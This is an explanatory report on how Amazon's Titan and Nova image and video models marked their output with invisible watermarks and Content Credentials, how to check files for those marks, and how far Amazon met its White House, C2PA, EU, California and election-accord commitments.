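# Amazon's AI watermarks, Content Credentials and election deepfake pledge

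## What Amazon promised and how AI content is marked

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, previewed its first AI image model, Titan Image Generator, in November 2023. A second image model, Nova Canvas, and a video model, Nova Reel, followed in December 2024. Amazon put hidden marks in the models' output so that people could trace a picture or video to its source. Over the same period, it made public promises about labeling AI content and about AI fakes in elections. Amazon retired the last version of Titan on 30 June 2026 and both Nova models on 30 September 2026, but the pictures and videos these models made are still in circulation.

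Some readers want to know whether an Amazon model made a particular file, and others want to judge whether Amazon kept its promises. Both need to know what a mark can show, because that determines how useful a promise to mark content is.

Amazon gave three undertakings, all of them voluntary:

- On 21 July 2023 it was one of seven companies that agreed to a set of AI safeguards with the White House, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).
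- On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, it signed the AI Elections Accord, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), a pledge by technology companies to limit convincing AI fakes of candidates and false AI content about how to vote.
- On 12 September 2024, as C2PA (2024) announced, it joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry body that maintains a standard for recording how a file came to be.

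Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was made or changed. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the commitments, let companies use provenance systems, watermarks or both, and Amazon ended up using both. Both differ from "AI detection" as most people understand it, in which software looks for telltale patterns in a picture and guesses whether AI made it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's watermark, stresses this difference and notes that even a reliable AI detector usually wouldn't show which system had made the picture.

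In AWS's April 2024 blog post *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*, Antje Barth of AWS typed the prompt "parrot eating a banana" and got a matching picture. By that October, Titan's images carried a watermark and a signed record by default, so a customer who typed the same prompt would have received a picture with both.

### How an invisible watermark works

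An invisible watermark is a signal built into the pixels of an image or video that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. As Amazon's Titan model generates an image, software shifts pixel values by small amounts to form a pattern. Some systems build the pattern in while the model is still composing the picture. Others, including Google's, add it to the finished picture with a separate program called an encoder. The pattern may carry no information beyond its presence, or it may carry a short string of bits called the payload, such as an identification number.

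The customer then saves the picture as a smaller JPEG, crops off one edge, brightens it and sends it to a colleague. Saving, cropping and brightening all change pixels, and a watermark meant for tracing has to survive them. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between the quality of the picture, the robustness of the mark and the size of the payload. A stronger signal withstands more editing, but at some point people start to see it.

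A watermark detector is software that tests a file for one particular watermark, without needing the original for comparison. It scores how strongly the pattern is present and reports a watermark if the score passes a set threshold. It does not look for other companies' watermarks. Barth also gave Titan's detector an AI-generated picture of a meerkat from another company's model, and it returned "NOT_GENERATED". The result was correct about Titan, which had not made the picture, but it would be wrong to read it as "not AI".

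Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the detector reports a watermark in an image that has none, such as a photograph of a real parrot. A false negative occurs when it misses a watermark, for instance because the Titan parrot has been edited so much that its score falls below the threshold. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of unwatermarked images whose score exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

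When Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems, they set each detector to give a false alarm on one in 1,000 unmarked pictures. At that rate, if a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures and only 20 are watermarked, about 10 of the other 9,980 will also trigger the detector. Even if it catches all 20 watermarked pictures, about a third of its alarms will be false. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence when there was already some reason to suspect the picture. The rate comes from Google's tests and doesn't show how accurate Amazon's detector is.

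All of this assumes ordinary use rather than a determined attacker. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) cites recent methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the image. It also rates a watermark on its own as open to forgery, meaning someone could add the mark to a picture the model never made. An attacker with free access to a detector can keep altering a picture until the mark is no longer detected. Partly for this reason, some companies keep their detectors private or share them only with selected partners such as journalists.

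California and European Union rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 call for public tools for detecting AI-generated content, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, worked with the human rights group WITNESS to examine thirteen companies, which did not include Amazon. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool.

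### How Content Credentials work

Metadata is information a file holds about its contents, such as the date, camera model or caption. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata. Content Credentials are metadata in C2PA's format, with cryptographic protection that lets a reader check whether someone has tampered with them.

1. Amazon's software writes a record of how it made the picture. The record consists of statements that C2PA (2025) calls assertions. In Titan's case, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024), they give the model, the platform and the type of task.
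2. The software computes a hash of the picture and puts it in the record. A hash is a short string that a mathematical formula derives from a file's data. The same data always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a different one, so the hash ties the record to this parrot and no other.
3. The software signs the record. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. A certificate identifies the signer.
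4. Months later, someone drops the file into a checking tool such as Verify, a public website. The tool checks the signature, looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on a trusted list, computes the hash afresh and compares it with the one in the record.

If someone paints out the banana, the hashes no longer match and the tool reports a problem. If they instead edit the record to credit a camera, the signature fails. They could replace the record with a new one signed with their own key, but the tool would then show a different or untrusted signer. When someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient", so the file keeps a history of its edits. Other programs may crop the parrot without updating the record.

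Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the C2PA standard in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* and concluded that people should not yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. They accept the underlying cryptography but criticize how the standard applies it. C2PA allows some parts of a file to be left out of the hash, for example, and the researchers changed the location data in a photograph from a Google Pixel phone without the checking tool detecting it. In another case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but one approved tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid.

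Credentials can also stop validating as they age. An image from a pilot program at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. C2PA's remedy is a trusted timestamp, which keeps a credential valid after the signer's certificate expires, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that attackers can replace timestamps undetected.

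Most of these attacks take skill, and they matter more in court than in a casual check of a picture. But expired certificates and disagreements between tools can affect anyone. A failed check on an old file may only mean that its certificate has expired, so it is worth trying a second tool before concluding that someone has tampered with the picture.

### What the two marks can and cannot show

If the customer then posts the parrot on a social network, the credentials will probably not survive. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was altered or synthetic, and only in a description they had to click to open. Screenshots and re-encoding can also remove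 credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Gowal and colleagues note that metadata is often lost by accident.

The watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels, which the site has to keep to show the picture. But reading it requires the owner's detector, which may reveal little more than that the mark of the owner's model is present. While the credentials were still attached, anyone with a web browser could have used them to see the model, the platform and the task. Credentials are also checked by an exact match, whereas watermark detection relies on scores and thresholds.

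The argument for using watermarks and Content Credentials together is that each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. If a file loses its Content Credentials but its watermark carries an identification number, a checking tool can use that number to find a stored copy of the lost record. C2PA calls this durable Content Credentials. Young and colleagues also favor the pairing as the most promising way to get results that a platform could safely show the public, though they expect that advanced attackers, such as states, could still defeat it.

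None of this shows whether a picture is truthful. According to C2PA, a valid credential means that the record is intact and comes from a known signer, but provenance alone cannot establish that the content is accurate. For example, a signed, genuine photograph of a flood can be published with the wrong year in its caption, while the AI-labeled parrot image could illustrate an accurate article about what parrots eat.

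Marks can also make real things look fake. If someone uses an AI editor to retouch one corner of a genuine news photograph, the result may carry an AI mark, and viewers may dismiss the whole scene. Young and colleagues call it a "reversal" attack when someone deceptively makes authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. To counter these attacks, they suggest that sites for checking content show which parts of a picture were edited.

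A picture may be AI-generated even if a check finds neither a watermark nor Content Credentials. The model that made it may not have added either, or a website may have stripped the credentials and heavy editing may have removed the watermark. The picture may also carry the watermark of a company whose detector nobody has tried. Even C2PA advises against judging a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has credentials.

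### Why Amazon has little control over where its pictures go

Amazon sold its image and video models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS product that, according to AWS's *Overview*, gives customers access to more than 100 AI models from suppliers including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Bedrock customers are typically businesses that build their own software on top of a model. VentureBeat's *Amazon unveils Titan image generating AI* reported that Titan launched as a tool for developers, not a standalone app. AWS's *Nova Canvas*, a document describing that model's uses and limits, says it is "designed for enterprise use cases".

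The customer's program sends Bedrock a prompt and gets back a finished picture. Amazon can mark the picture before sending it, and it can offer a detector. Once the file has been delivered, the customer may put it in an advertisement, convert it to another format with software that drops the credentials, or pass it to an agency that posts it on Instagram, all without Amazon knowing.

Social networks decide whether an uploaded picture keeps its metadata, whether to check it for watermarks, and whether to label the post or take it down. For Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled the most, at 67%. YouTube labeled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. The test files came from Google, Meta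 and OpenAI tools, so the figures do not measure Amazon's marks, but a Titan picture would have had to pass through the same platforms to reach most viewers.

The elections accord also treats business suppliers differently, by leaving out models intended primarily for business use. Titan did not fully fit that description, because in April 2024 AWS also made it available in PartyRock, a playground where people could build small AI apps without writing code or giving a credit card number.

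## How to check whether an image or video came from an Amazon model

Anyone can start by reading a file's Content Credentials in a free public tool. The next check is Amazon's watermark detector, though it may no longer be running. After that, the only option is to ask whoever made the file for their records. Which checks can work depends on the model and when the file was made, because Amazon added its marks in stages.

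### Which marks each model added

Titan put an invisible watermark into every image by default from its November 2023 preview onward. On 20 September 2024, AWS announced that both versions of Titan now also added Content Credentials by default. A Titan image from June 2024, for example, therefore has a watermark but no credentials.

Nova Canvas, which AWS launched on 3 December 2024, added both marks. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), a service card covering the model's intended uses, design choices, test results and limits, describes the same credentials as Titan's but gives no start date for them.

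Nova Reel watermarked its videos from launch, but its first version didn't add Content Credentials. The second version, Reel 1.1, came out in April 2025, and its videos carry credentials if customers made them on or after 17 June 2025, according to AWS News Feed's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* (2025).

| Model | Invisible watermark | Content Credentials | What the credentials record |
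|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image Generator v1 and v2 | All images | From September 2024 | Model, platform, task type |
| Nova Canvas | All images | Yes, start date not given | Model, platform, task type |
| Nova Reel 1.0 | All videos | None | Nothing |
| Nova Reel 1.1 | All videos | Videos made from 17 June 2025 | Model and platform |

Dates alone can sometimes rule out a model. A video that was online before December 2024 can't have come from Reel, and a fake picture of an event in November 2026 can't have come from any of these models, since Amazon had retired them all by then.

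A video's length and sound can also help identify its source. According to AWS's service card for its video model, *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025), Reel 1.0 made videos of up to six seconds and Reel 1.1 up to two minutes, both without audio. If a Reel video has a soundtrack, someone added it with another program, which may have dropped the credentials.

### Reading the credentials

The first step is to find the copy of the file most likely to still have its Content Credentials. Social networks usually strip them, so a copy from the original sender or the maker's own website is better than one saved from a feed. A screenshot won't contain them. The next step is to upload the file to Verify, the public checking site, which doesn't require an Amazon account.

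A valid credential that names an Amazon model, with Bedrock as the platform, is the strongest evidence an outsider can get. It does not show that the whole picture is synthetic, because Amazon's image models also edited photographs. Titan could remove the background from a real photo, and Canvas's "virtual try-on" feature could put a new jacket on a real person. The task type in the credential can help distinguish an invented scene from a retouched one.

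Reel's credentials don't include a task type. Customers could supply a photograph as the opening frame, so a valid credential on a Reel video doesn't show whether the place or person in that frame is real.

If Verify finds no credentials, you have learned very little about where the file came from. According to *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, a page of AWS's Bedrock user guide, Verify should identify a Titan image "unless the metadata has been removed". The file could also be an early Titan image, a Reel 1.0 video, the output of another company's model or an ordinary photograph.

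If a credential names Amazon but fails the check, the cause may be an edit or just an expired certificate, so the failure is not a sign that Amazon had nothing to do with the file.

### Running Amazon's detector

When Amazon announced Titan's watermark, Gizmodo noted that it was unclear what kind of mark it was or how outsiders could check for it. Five months later, on 23 April 2024, AWS (2024) answered the second question by releasing a detector for Titan images. It named news organizations, risk analysts and fraud teams among the possible users.

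To check a picture in the Bedrock console, the website where customers manage the service, a user uploaded it and pressed a button. Programmers could instead check pictures automatically with DetectGeneratedContent, an API (a way for one program to use another). AWS released the API as a preview, so it could still change. Both methods worked only in AWS's Northern Virginia and Oregon regions, and using the console required an AWS account.

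The API returned a result and a confidence level. When Antje Barth of AWS submitted a Titan picture of a green iguana, it returned "GENERATED" with "HIGH" confidence. *Attack on AWS Bedrock's 'Titan'* (Wickens and Schulz, 2024), a report from the security company HiddenLayer, lists four possible answers from the console: no watermark detected, or a watermark detected with low, medium or high confidence. AWS warned that confidence might be low if someone had modified the picture. It did not say how often a "high" answer would be wrong, so the levels can't be read as probabilities.

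A positive result means only that Amazon's watermark is somewhere in the picture. The watermark may come from an edit to a real photograph. Unlike a Content Credential, it has no task type to help show whether the picture was edited or generated from scratch.

A negative result on an untouched file is good evidence that it didn't come from a model the detector covers. The evidence is much weaker if the file has been cropped and compressed several times. A negative result also doesn't rule out other companies' models, even those available through Amazon's Bedrock service. Barth, for example, made the meerkat picture with Stable Diffusion XL on Bedrock. This limitation is easy to miss because AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock*, a reference list of permissions, describes the tool as detecting whether content "is generated using Amazon Bedrock".

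The detector did come to cover Nova Canvas. By August 2026, AWS listed Canvas alongside Titan as a source of watermarks it could read.

It is less clear whether the detector worked on video. In the Reel service card, AWS states that "the detection solution" can check whether a video came from a Nova model. But the console accepted only JPG and PNG pictures, and the user guide did not list Reel among the models it covered. Amazon may have had a video detector internally, but its instructions to customers gave no way to check a video. Someone could upload a single frame as a picture, but there was no sign that the image detector was built to read Reel's mark, so a negative result would not be evidence that the video came from somewhere else.

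### Whether the detector still works

The evidence on this conflicts. In August 2026, two months after the last version of Titan became unavailable, AWS still had step-by-step instructions for the detector in its user guide. There it described both the console tool and the API as a preview, although it had called the console tool "generally available" in 2024. It also warned that its latest software kits did not include the detection API, so programmers would need to install a separate version.

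In November 2026, Barking Iguana's *Proving Where AI Content Came From* reported that neither the Bedrock user guide nor the API reference gave any way to run a detector. Barking Iguana is a software blog whose author writes with help from a language model. The post describes reading the documentation, not trying the tool, and its author may have missed the page. If the post is right, AWS took the instructions down between August and November, around the time it retired Canvas.

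The permissions list doesn't show whether AWS has withdrawn the DetectGeneratedContent API. In July 2026, AWS still listed a permission for the API but left it out of the table of operations that programs can call. The omission looks like a sign of withdrawal but may mean nothing, because the API was missing from the standard software kits anyway.

Bedrock might also reject a detection request that names a retired model. In Barth's demonstration, the request had to name the model whose watermark the detector should look for, and Bedrock rejects requests to retired models. Anyone who now asks Reel for a video gets an error message, according to AWS's *Nova Reel*. But a detector doesn't need the model to generate anything, so Amazon could keep one running for years after the model has gone.

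On balance, planning on having the detector would be unwise. An AWS customer can check for it in a few minutes by opening the Bedrock console in one of the two American regions and looking for "Watermark detection" under Safeguards. If the tool is there, the first picture to upload is one known to be Amazon's, such as a Canvas image with valid credentials. If the detector misses it, negative results on other pictures can't be trusted.

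If the tool has gone, the watermarks are still in the pictures, but the public has no documented way to read them.

### How much a detector result is worth

AWS calls the detection "highly accurate" and says results may be less accurate for modified images, but gives no figures for either claim. Its service cards for Titan, Canvas and Reel don't give the share of watermarks the detector finds, the share of unmarked pictures it wrongly flags, or the kinds of editing a watermark survives. The Titan card, *Amazon Titan Image Generator*, has a section headed "Robustness", but it covers whether similar prompts produce similar pictures. The Canvas and Reel cards use the word in the same way.

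AWS did publish test results for other features. In the Canvas card, for example, it reports that the model's filters blocked 98.8% of harmful prompts in a test set of about 3,000. A similar figure for the watermark would be more useful to a newsroom than the word "accurate".

When it launched the detector, AWS also described the watermarks as "designed to be tamper-resistant". Wickens and Schulz reported in October 2024 that attackers had been able to add Titan's watermark to pictures the model had not made and remove it from pictures the model had made. AWS confirmed the problem and said it had changed the watermarking on 13 September 2024 so that Titan marked only the parts of a picture it had modified.

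Since the fix, a positive result on an edited photograph may come from one small retouched area, and cropping out that area may also remove the watermark. A positive result on a picture from before the fix needs support from other evidence. AWS repaired the flaw that these researchers reported, but it has published no tests showing how "tamper-resistant" the watermark is against other attacks.

Without real error rates, a reader can only try plausible ones. Suppose a picture agency checks 10,000 images, of which 50 come from Titan or Canvas, 2,000 come from other companies' AI models, and 7,950 are photographs. Suppose also that the detector finds 95% of the Amazon images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. All of these figures are assumptions. On average, the results would be as follows.

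| Source of the images | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon models | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Other AI models | 2,000 | 2 | 1,998 |
| Photographs | 7,950 | about 8 | about 7,942 |
| All images | 10,000 | about 57 | about 9,943 |

About 83% of the flagged images are Amazon's (47.5 out of 57), so roughly one flag in six is false. A flag is a good reason to investigate a picture, but too weak to support a published accusation.

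Only about one in 4,000 of the images the detector did not flag came from an Amazon model, so a negative result is strong evidence that an image is not Amazon's. But it is almost useless for telling whether an image is AI-made, because 20.5% of all the images are AI-made and the share among the unflagged ones is still about 20%.

The 83% depends heavily on the assumptions. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the other images instead of 0.1%, only about a third of the flagged images would be Amazon's. The share would also be about a third if the error rate stayed at 0.1% but the collection held five Amazon images instead of 50. Collections of new pictures are increasingly likely to hold so few, because Amazon's retired models no longer produce images. Counting only "high" confidence answers would probably work like raising the threshold.

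### Asking for the maker's records

AWS says Bedrock does not store customers' prompts or the images it makes for them, so Amazon can't be expected to look up a picture. But customers could choose to keep their prompts, images and related data in their own AWS storage, and Reel automatically delivered its videos there. For longer videos made of several shots, Reel delivered both the complete video and a separate file for each six-second shot, which could help trace a short clip.

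The original file is the most useful thing to ask for, because its credentials may still be intact. If the maker still has it, you can repeat the check in Verify with that file.

Whoever generated the image may also have kept a log. Barking Iguana recommends that companies record the model and its version, the request number, the prompt and a hash of the finished file each time they generate an image. A matching hash identifies an unaltered copy, but if the picture has been cropped or recompressed, someone has to compare the images by eye or with image-matching software. A log works for any company's model and remains usable after the model is retired.

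A company could leave an embarrassing picture out of its log or add an entry after the fact, so the log is stronger evidence when it matches something the company doesn't control, such as a valid credential. If the company kept no log, it can't create a trustworthy one later.

All this assumes that the checker knows who made the picture. An agency checking its own archive does, and a court may be able to order a company to hand over its files. A reporter with an anonymous image from a social network usually has nobody to ask. If the credentials are also gone and the detector is unavailable, the reporter can't use Amazon's marks to tell whether the image came from an Amazon model.

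## How much of Amazon's AI content is marked

A credential check or watermark detector only helps with files that carry a mark. Amazon watermarked everything that Titan, Canvas and Reel made, so its coverage of images and video was good while those models ran. Those models are no longer available, and Amazon's main documents on two newer models, an image generator and a speech generator, don't mention a mark. European law has required marking since August 2026.

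### The White House commitment

In July 2023, Amazon and six other companies agreed to develop robust ways for people to tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated. They also agreed that marks on this content should identify the service or model that made it, and to develop tools to check whether their own systems had made a file.

The commitment had several limits:

- It did not cover text.
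- It applied to each company's own publicly available systems, and only to those introduced after the company had developed a way to mark their output. On a natural reading, that leaves out other companies' models on Bedrock.
- It applied only to models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023. For images, the benchmark was OpenAI's DALL-E 2.
- It left out content that is "readily distinguishable from reality" and content that people would recognize as a company's AI, such as the default voice of an assistant.

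Amazon presented Titan's watermark as part of keeping this promise. According to ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* (2023), Vasi Philomin, AWS's vice president for generative AI, told The Verge that the watermark was among the commitments Amazon had made at the White House. Philomin also said it "cannot be cropped or compressed out". AWS was more careful in its later warning about modified images.

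Amazon largely did what it had agreed to do for images. It marked every picture and provided a detector to read the mark. It did less for video. The only mark on a Reel 1.0 video was a watermark that customers had no documented way to read, so it did not help viewers learn where the video came from.

### What joining C2PA committed Amazon to

Amazon joined the steering committee of the C2PA coalition on 12 September 2024. The other members then included Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony.

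In C2PA's announcement, Amazon promised to attach credentials to Titan images, which it did eight days later, and to build credentials into AWS Elemental MediaConvert, a service that converts video files for broadcasting and streaming. Amazon said the MediaConvert credentials would let news organizations and sports broadcasters establish where their footage came from, and let their partners check it before posting. These credentials help authenticate real footage, but they don't increase the share of AI content that carries a mark.

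Membership did not require Amazon to put Content Credentials on everything its models made. Less than three months after joining, Amazon launched Reel 1.0 without them, and it never added them to that version.

A seat on the committee also doesn't seem to oblige a company to show credentials to the public. Google and Meta were members before Amazon, yet Google's YouTube stripped the credentials from The Washington Post's test video, and Meta's Instagram left most of Indicator's AI test posts unlabeled.

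Adding Content Credentials still made a practical difference, because outsiders can read them without relying on Amazon. When Titan launched, VentureBeat pointed out that Amazon's private watermark departed from the standard other companies were adopting. Outsiders needed Amazon to give them a way to read that watermark. Having an alternative matters more now that Amazon may have withdrawn its detector.

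### Which outputs carry a mark

Amazon's use of marking is easiest to judge by type of output, because calculating a percentage would require knowing how many files each model produced. In the table below, "undocumented" means that Amazon's main documents on the model mention neither a watermark nor credentials, though the model may still add either.

| Output | Marked? | Available in December 2026? |
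|---|---|---|
| Titan images | Yes | No, retired 30 June 2026 |
| Nova Canvas images | Yes | No, retired 30 September 2026 |
| Nova Reel videos | Yes, but Reel 1.0 added only a watermark | No, retired 30 September 2026 |
| Nova 2 Omni images | Undocumented | Unclear |
| Nova Sonic speech | Undocumented | Second version kept, first due to end in September 2026 |
| Other companies' models on Bedrock | Depends on the supplier | Yes |

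Amazon previewed **Nova 2 Omni** on 2 December 2025. The model accepts text, images, video and speech, produces text and images, and can edit existing pictures. AWS offered early access in *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025) to customers of Nova Forge, its service for building custom versions of Nova models, and told others to ask their account team.

AWS mentioned no watermark or credentials in that notice. Amazon also mentioned neither in its 26-page technical report on the Nova 2 models, which has a section on responsible AI. Omni's images may still be marked, because Amazon has sometimes announced marks separately. Reel 1.1, for example, gained credentials about two months after its release.

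The gap matters because Omni's pictures are better than those of Canvas, the model Amazon is known to have marked. For the technical report, an outside company had people compare images by Omni and other models from 1,000 prompts, without telling them which model was which. Counting each tie as half a win, Omni scored 85.8% against Canvas overall and 86.9% on prompts for pictures of people, the largest category.

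Customers must ask for access to Omni, so it will probably produce far fewer pictures than a model that any AWS customer can switch on. That reduces the practical risk, but anyone who comes across an Omni picture can't rely on finding a mark in it.

Nova Sonic is Amazon's model for spoken conversations, such as customer service calls. Amazon's technical report covers the second version, Nova 2 Sonic, but mentions no audio watermark. The table of contents in AWS's *Developer Guide for Amazon Nova 2* (2025) lists sections on Sonic's voices, languages and telephone connections, but none on marking.

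Amazon would have a weak case for arguing that Sonic fell under the White House commitment's exception for assistants' default voices. Sonic does come with ready-made voices, 18 of which Amazon tested for the report, but the exception was for voices that people would recognize as a company's AI. Someone who calls a bank and hears a Sonic voice has no particular reason to think of Amazon, and Amazon itself advertises the conversations as "human-like". However, the commitment gave no benchmark for deciding which speech models were powerful enough to be covered.

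Amazon also produces synthetic speech through Alexa and its Polly text-to-speech service, and it offers advertisers tools that generate images and video. The documents on Titan and Nova don't establish whether the output of these separate products is marked, so an advertisement made with Amazon's tools may not carry the same marks as a Canvas image.

Whether other companies' models on Bedrock mark their output depends on the supplier. One supplier is Anthropic, whose Claude models AWS sells through Bedrock. According to PhotoWorkout's *Anthropic Now Watermarks Claude’s Text and Signs Its Images*, Claude models released since 2 August 2026 put an invisible watermark in text and Content Credentials on images. The policy applies worldwide but excludes older Claude models, and customers would need to check whether it covers Claude on Bedrock. When Anthropic confirmed the change, it had not yet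 released a public detector for the text watermark.

### The retirements and what replaced the old models

Amazon closed its image and video models to new customers about six months before shutting them down. AWS's *Model lifecycle* describes this period as the "Legacy" stage, in which existing customers can still use a model. The last version of Titan entered that stage on 30 December 2025, and Canvas and Reel followed on 30 March 2026.

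After a model's end date, requests to it fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider. A few new Canvas pictures could therefore still appear, so the retirement dates are a very good guide to a file's origin but not proof.

In July 2026, The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* cited a Business Insider report that Amazon was moving its resources to a single new frontier model, one meant to compete with the most advanced available. Amazon was winding down models including Canvas, Reel and Omni. It would keep supporting them for existing customers, at least for a time, but would no longer prioritize their development. It was keeping Nova 2 Sonic and Nova 2 Lite, which produces text. An Amazon spokesperson denied that the company was retreating and said AI models remained among the most important things it was working on.

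Omni's current status is unclear. AWS's *Amazon Nova Documentation* still listed it in June 2026, and the July report suggested that existing customers could continue to use it. Its absence from AWS's table of models due for retirement is only weak evidence that Amazon will keep it, because that version of the table dates from May, before the reported decision. Omni was probably no longer a priority by the summer, though some customers may still have access.

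Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) describes it as a model for software engineering and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. TrustList's *Ergo*, a software directory entry that draws on Amazon's model card, states that this release takes in and produces only text. A directory is a weak source, but the description fits the uses Amazon gives for the model. If it is right, Ergo does not replace Canvas or Reel, and it falls outside the White House commitment.

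Ergo is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. In *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, encouraging people to modify the model and build it into commercial products. Amazon could mark every picture Titan made before sending it to the customer, but it has no such control over a copy of Ergo running on someone else's computer. If Amazon releases an image model in the same way, it will have to build the watermark into the model itself, and users may still find ways to remove it.

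### The European Union's marking rules

The seven companies intended their White House commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In the EU, such regulation took effect on 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read, and to make sure it is detectable as AI-generated. Unlike the White House commitment, it covers text as well as images, audio and video.

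Systems already on the market may have had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, written before the August start date, EU lawmakers had agreed on this transition period, subject to formal adoption. That deadline has also passed, so systems in use today must comply whether or not the extension was adopted. Companies don't have to mark content that was already available before 2 August.

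Whether lawmakers adopted the transition period matters for judging Canvas and Reel, which AWS offered from its Irish data centers. If they did, both models were no longer available by the time their deadline arrived. If they did not, Article 50 applied to the models' last two months. Canvas images carried two marks by then, so they would have been in a fairly strong position. AWS offered version 1.0 of Reel from Ireland, and a regulator might have questioned whether its watermark alone made the videos "detectable".

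Nova 2 Sonic and Omni date from December 2025, so any transition period for them has ended. Ergo came out after August and would not have qualified for one. If Amazon provides any of these as an AI system in the EU, it now needs a way to mark the output.

That "if" matters because the duty falls on providers of AI systems, not on companies that only supply the underlying model. If a French company uses Sonic to build a voice assistant and sells it under its own name, the French company is probably the provider, and so has to make sure the speech is marked. Amazon would be the provider of products it offers under its own name, which could include the website where people can try Nova models without using Bedrock. A business customer therefore shouldn't assume that Amazon has taken care of the marking, and should ask before launching a product in Europe.

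The EU has also published a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply. As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither Amazon nor AWS was listed as a signatory to that section or to the other one, which covers labeling deepfakes and some AI-generated text.

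A company can decline to sign the code without breaking the law, but it must then show in some other way that it meets Article 50. The Commission warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information from regulators. They may also have to compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the differences.

The list does not give companies' reasons for not signing. Amazon may have found the code less useful after retreating from image and video models, but that is speculation, and the code also covers the speech and text that Amazon's models still produce. A company can sign only the section on marking, even if it supplies just models or marking tools, so Amazon could have joined without being a provider under Article 50. Its absence is notable mainly because it made voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024 alongside several of the companies now on the list.

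### California's AI Transparency Act

California's law also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to any company that makes a generative AI system that has more than one million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. The company must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and version, and the time of creation. The Titan and Canvas credentials are not known to record all of this. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to a text-only Ergo.

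Whether the law applies to Amazon depends on the product. Omni is unlikely to be covered because its preview is restricted. Sonic is harder to judge because most people hear it through another company's service, and it is unclear whether they count as Amazon's users. Alexa is the most likely to be covered because it is a consumer product with a very large audience, though there could be a dispute over whether an assistant's spoken replies are the kind of audio the law is meant to cover.

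A 2025 amendment could make Amazon's older marks more useful. From January 2027, it requires large social networks to check uploaded files for provenance data, tell users when the data shows that AI made the content, and avoid knowingly removing the data where that is technically feasible. If the networks comply, a Canvas picture posted in 2027 should keep its credentials, but copies that lost theirs in earlier uploads will not get them back.

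## Whether Amazon kept its election deepfake pledge

Amazon kept the part of its election pledge about marking AI pictures, and it reported having rules against impersonation and staff to enforce them. It told the public little about this work, and outsiders can't tell how many election fakes, if any, it caught on its own services. In February 2025, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, credited Amazon with meeting five of the accord's eight commitments. The center based that score entirely on Amazon's own account, and three of the five ratings look generous.

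### What the companies agreed to

The companies that signed the AI Elections Accord agreed to tackle "deceptive AI election content", meaning two kinds of convincing AI-generated audio, video and images. One kind fakes or alters the appearance, voice or actions of a candidate, election official or other key figure in an election. The other gives voters false information about when, where or how they can vote. A cloned voice announcing the wrong polling day would count, but a chatbot's written answer with the same wrong date would not, because the definition leaves out text. It also leaves out fakes made without AI, though the companies acknowledged that these "cheapfakes" can serve the same purposes.

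In plain words, the companies made eight commitments:

1. Develop technology to reduce the risk from these fakes, such as watermarks and signed metadata.
2. Assess their AI models for the risk that people will use them to make such fakes.
3. Try to detect the fakes on their own platforms.
4. Respond appropriately to the ones they find.
5. Share good practice, and explore ways to share tools, with other companies.
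6. Tell the public how they deal with the fakes.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Help the public learn about the fakes and how to guard against them.

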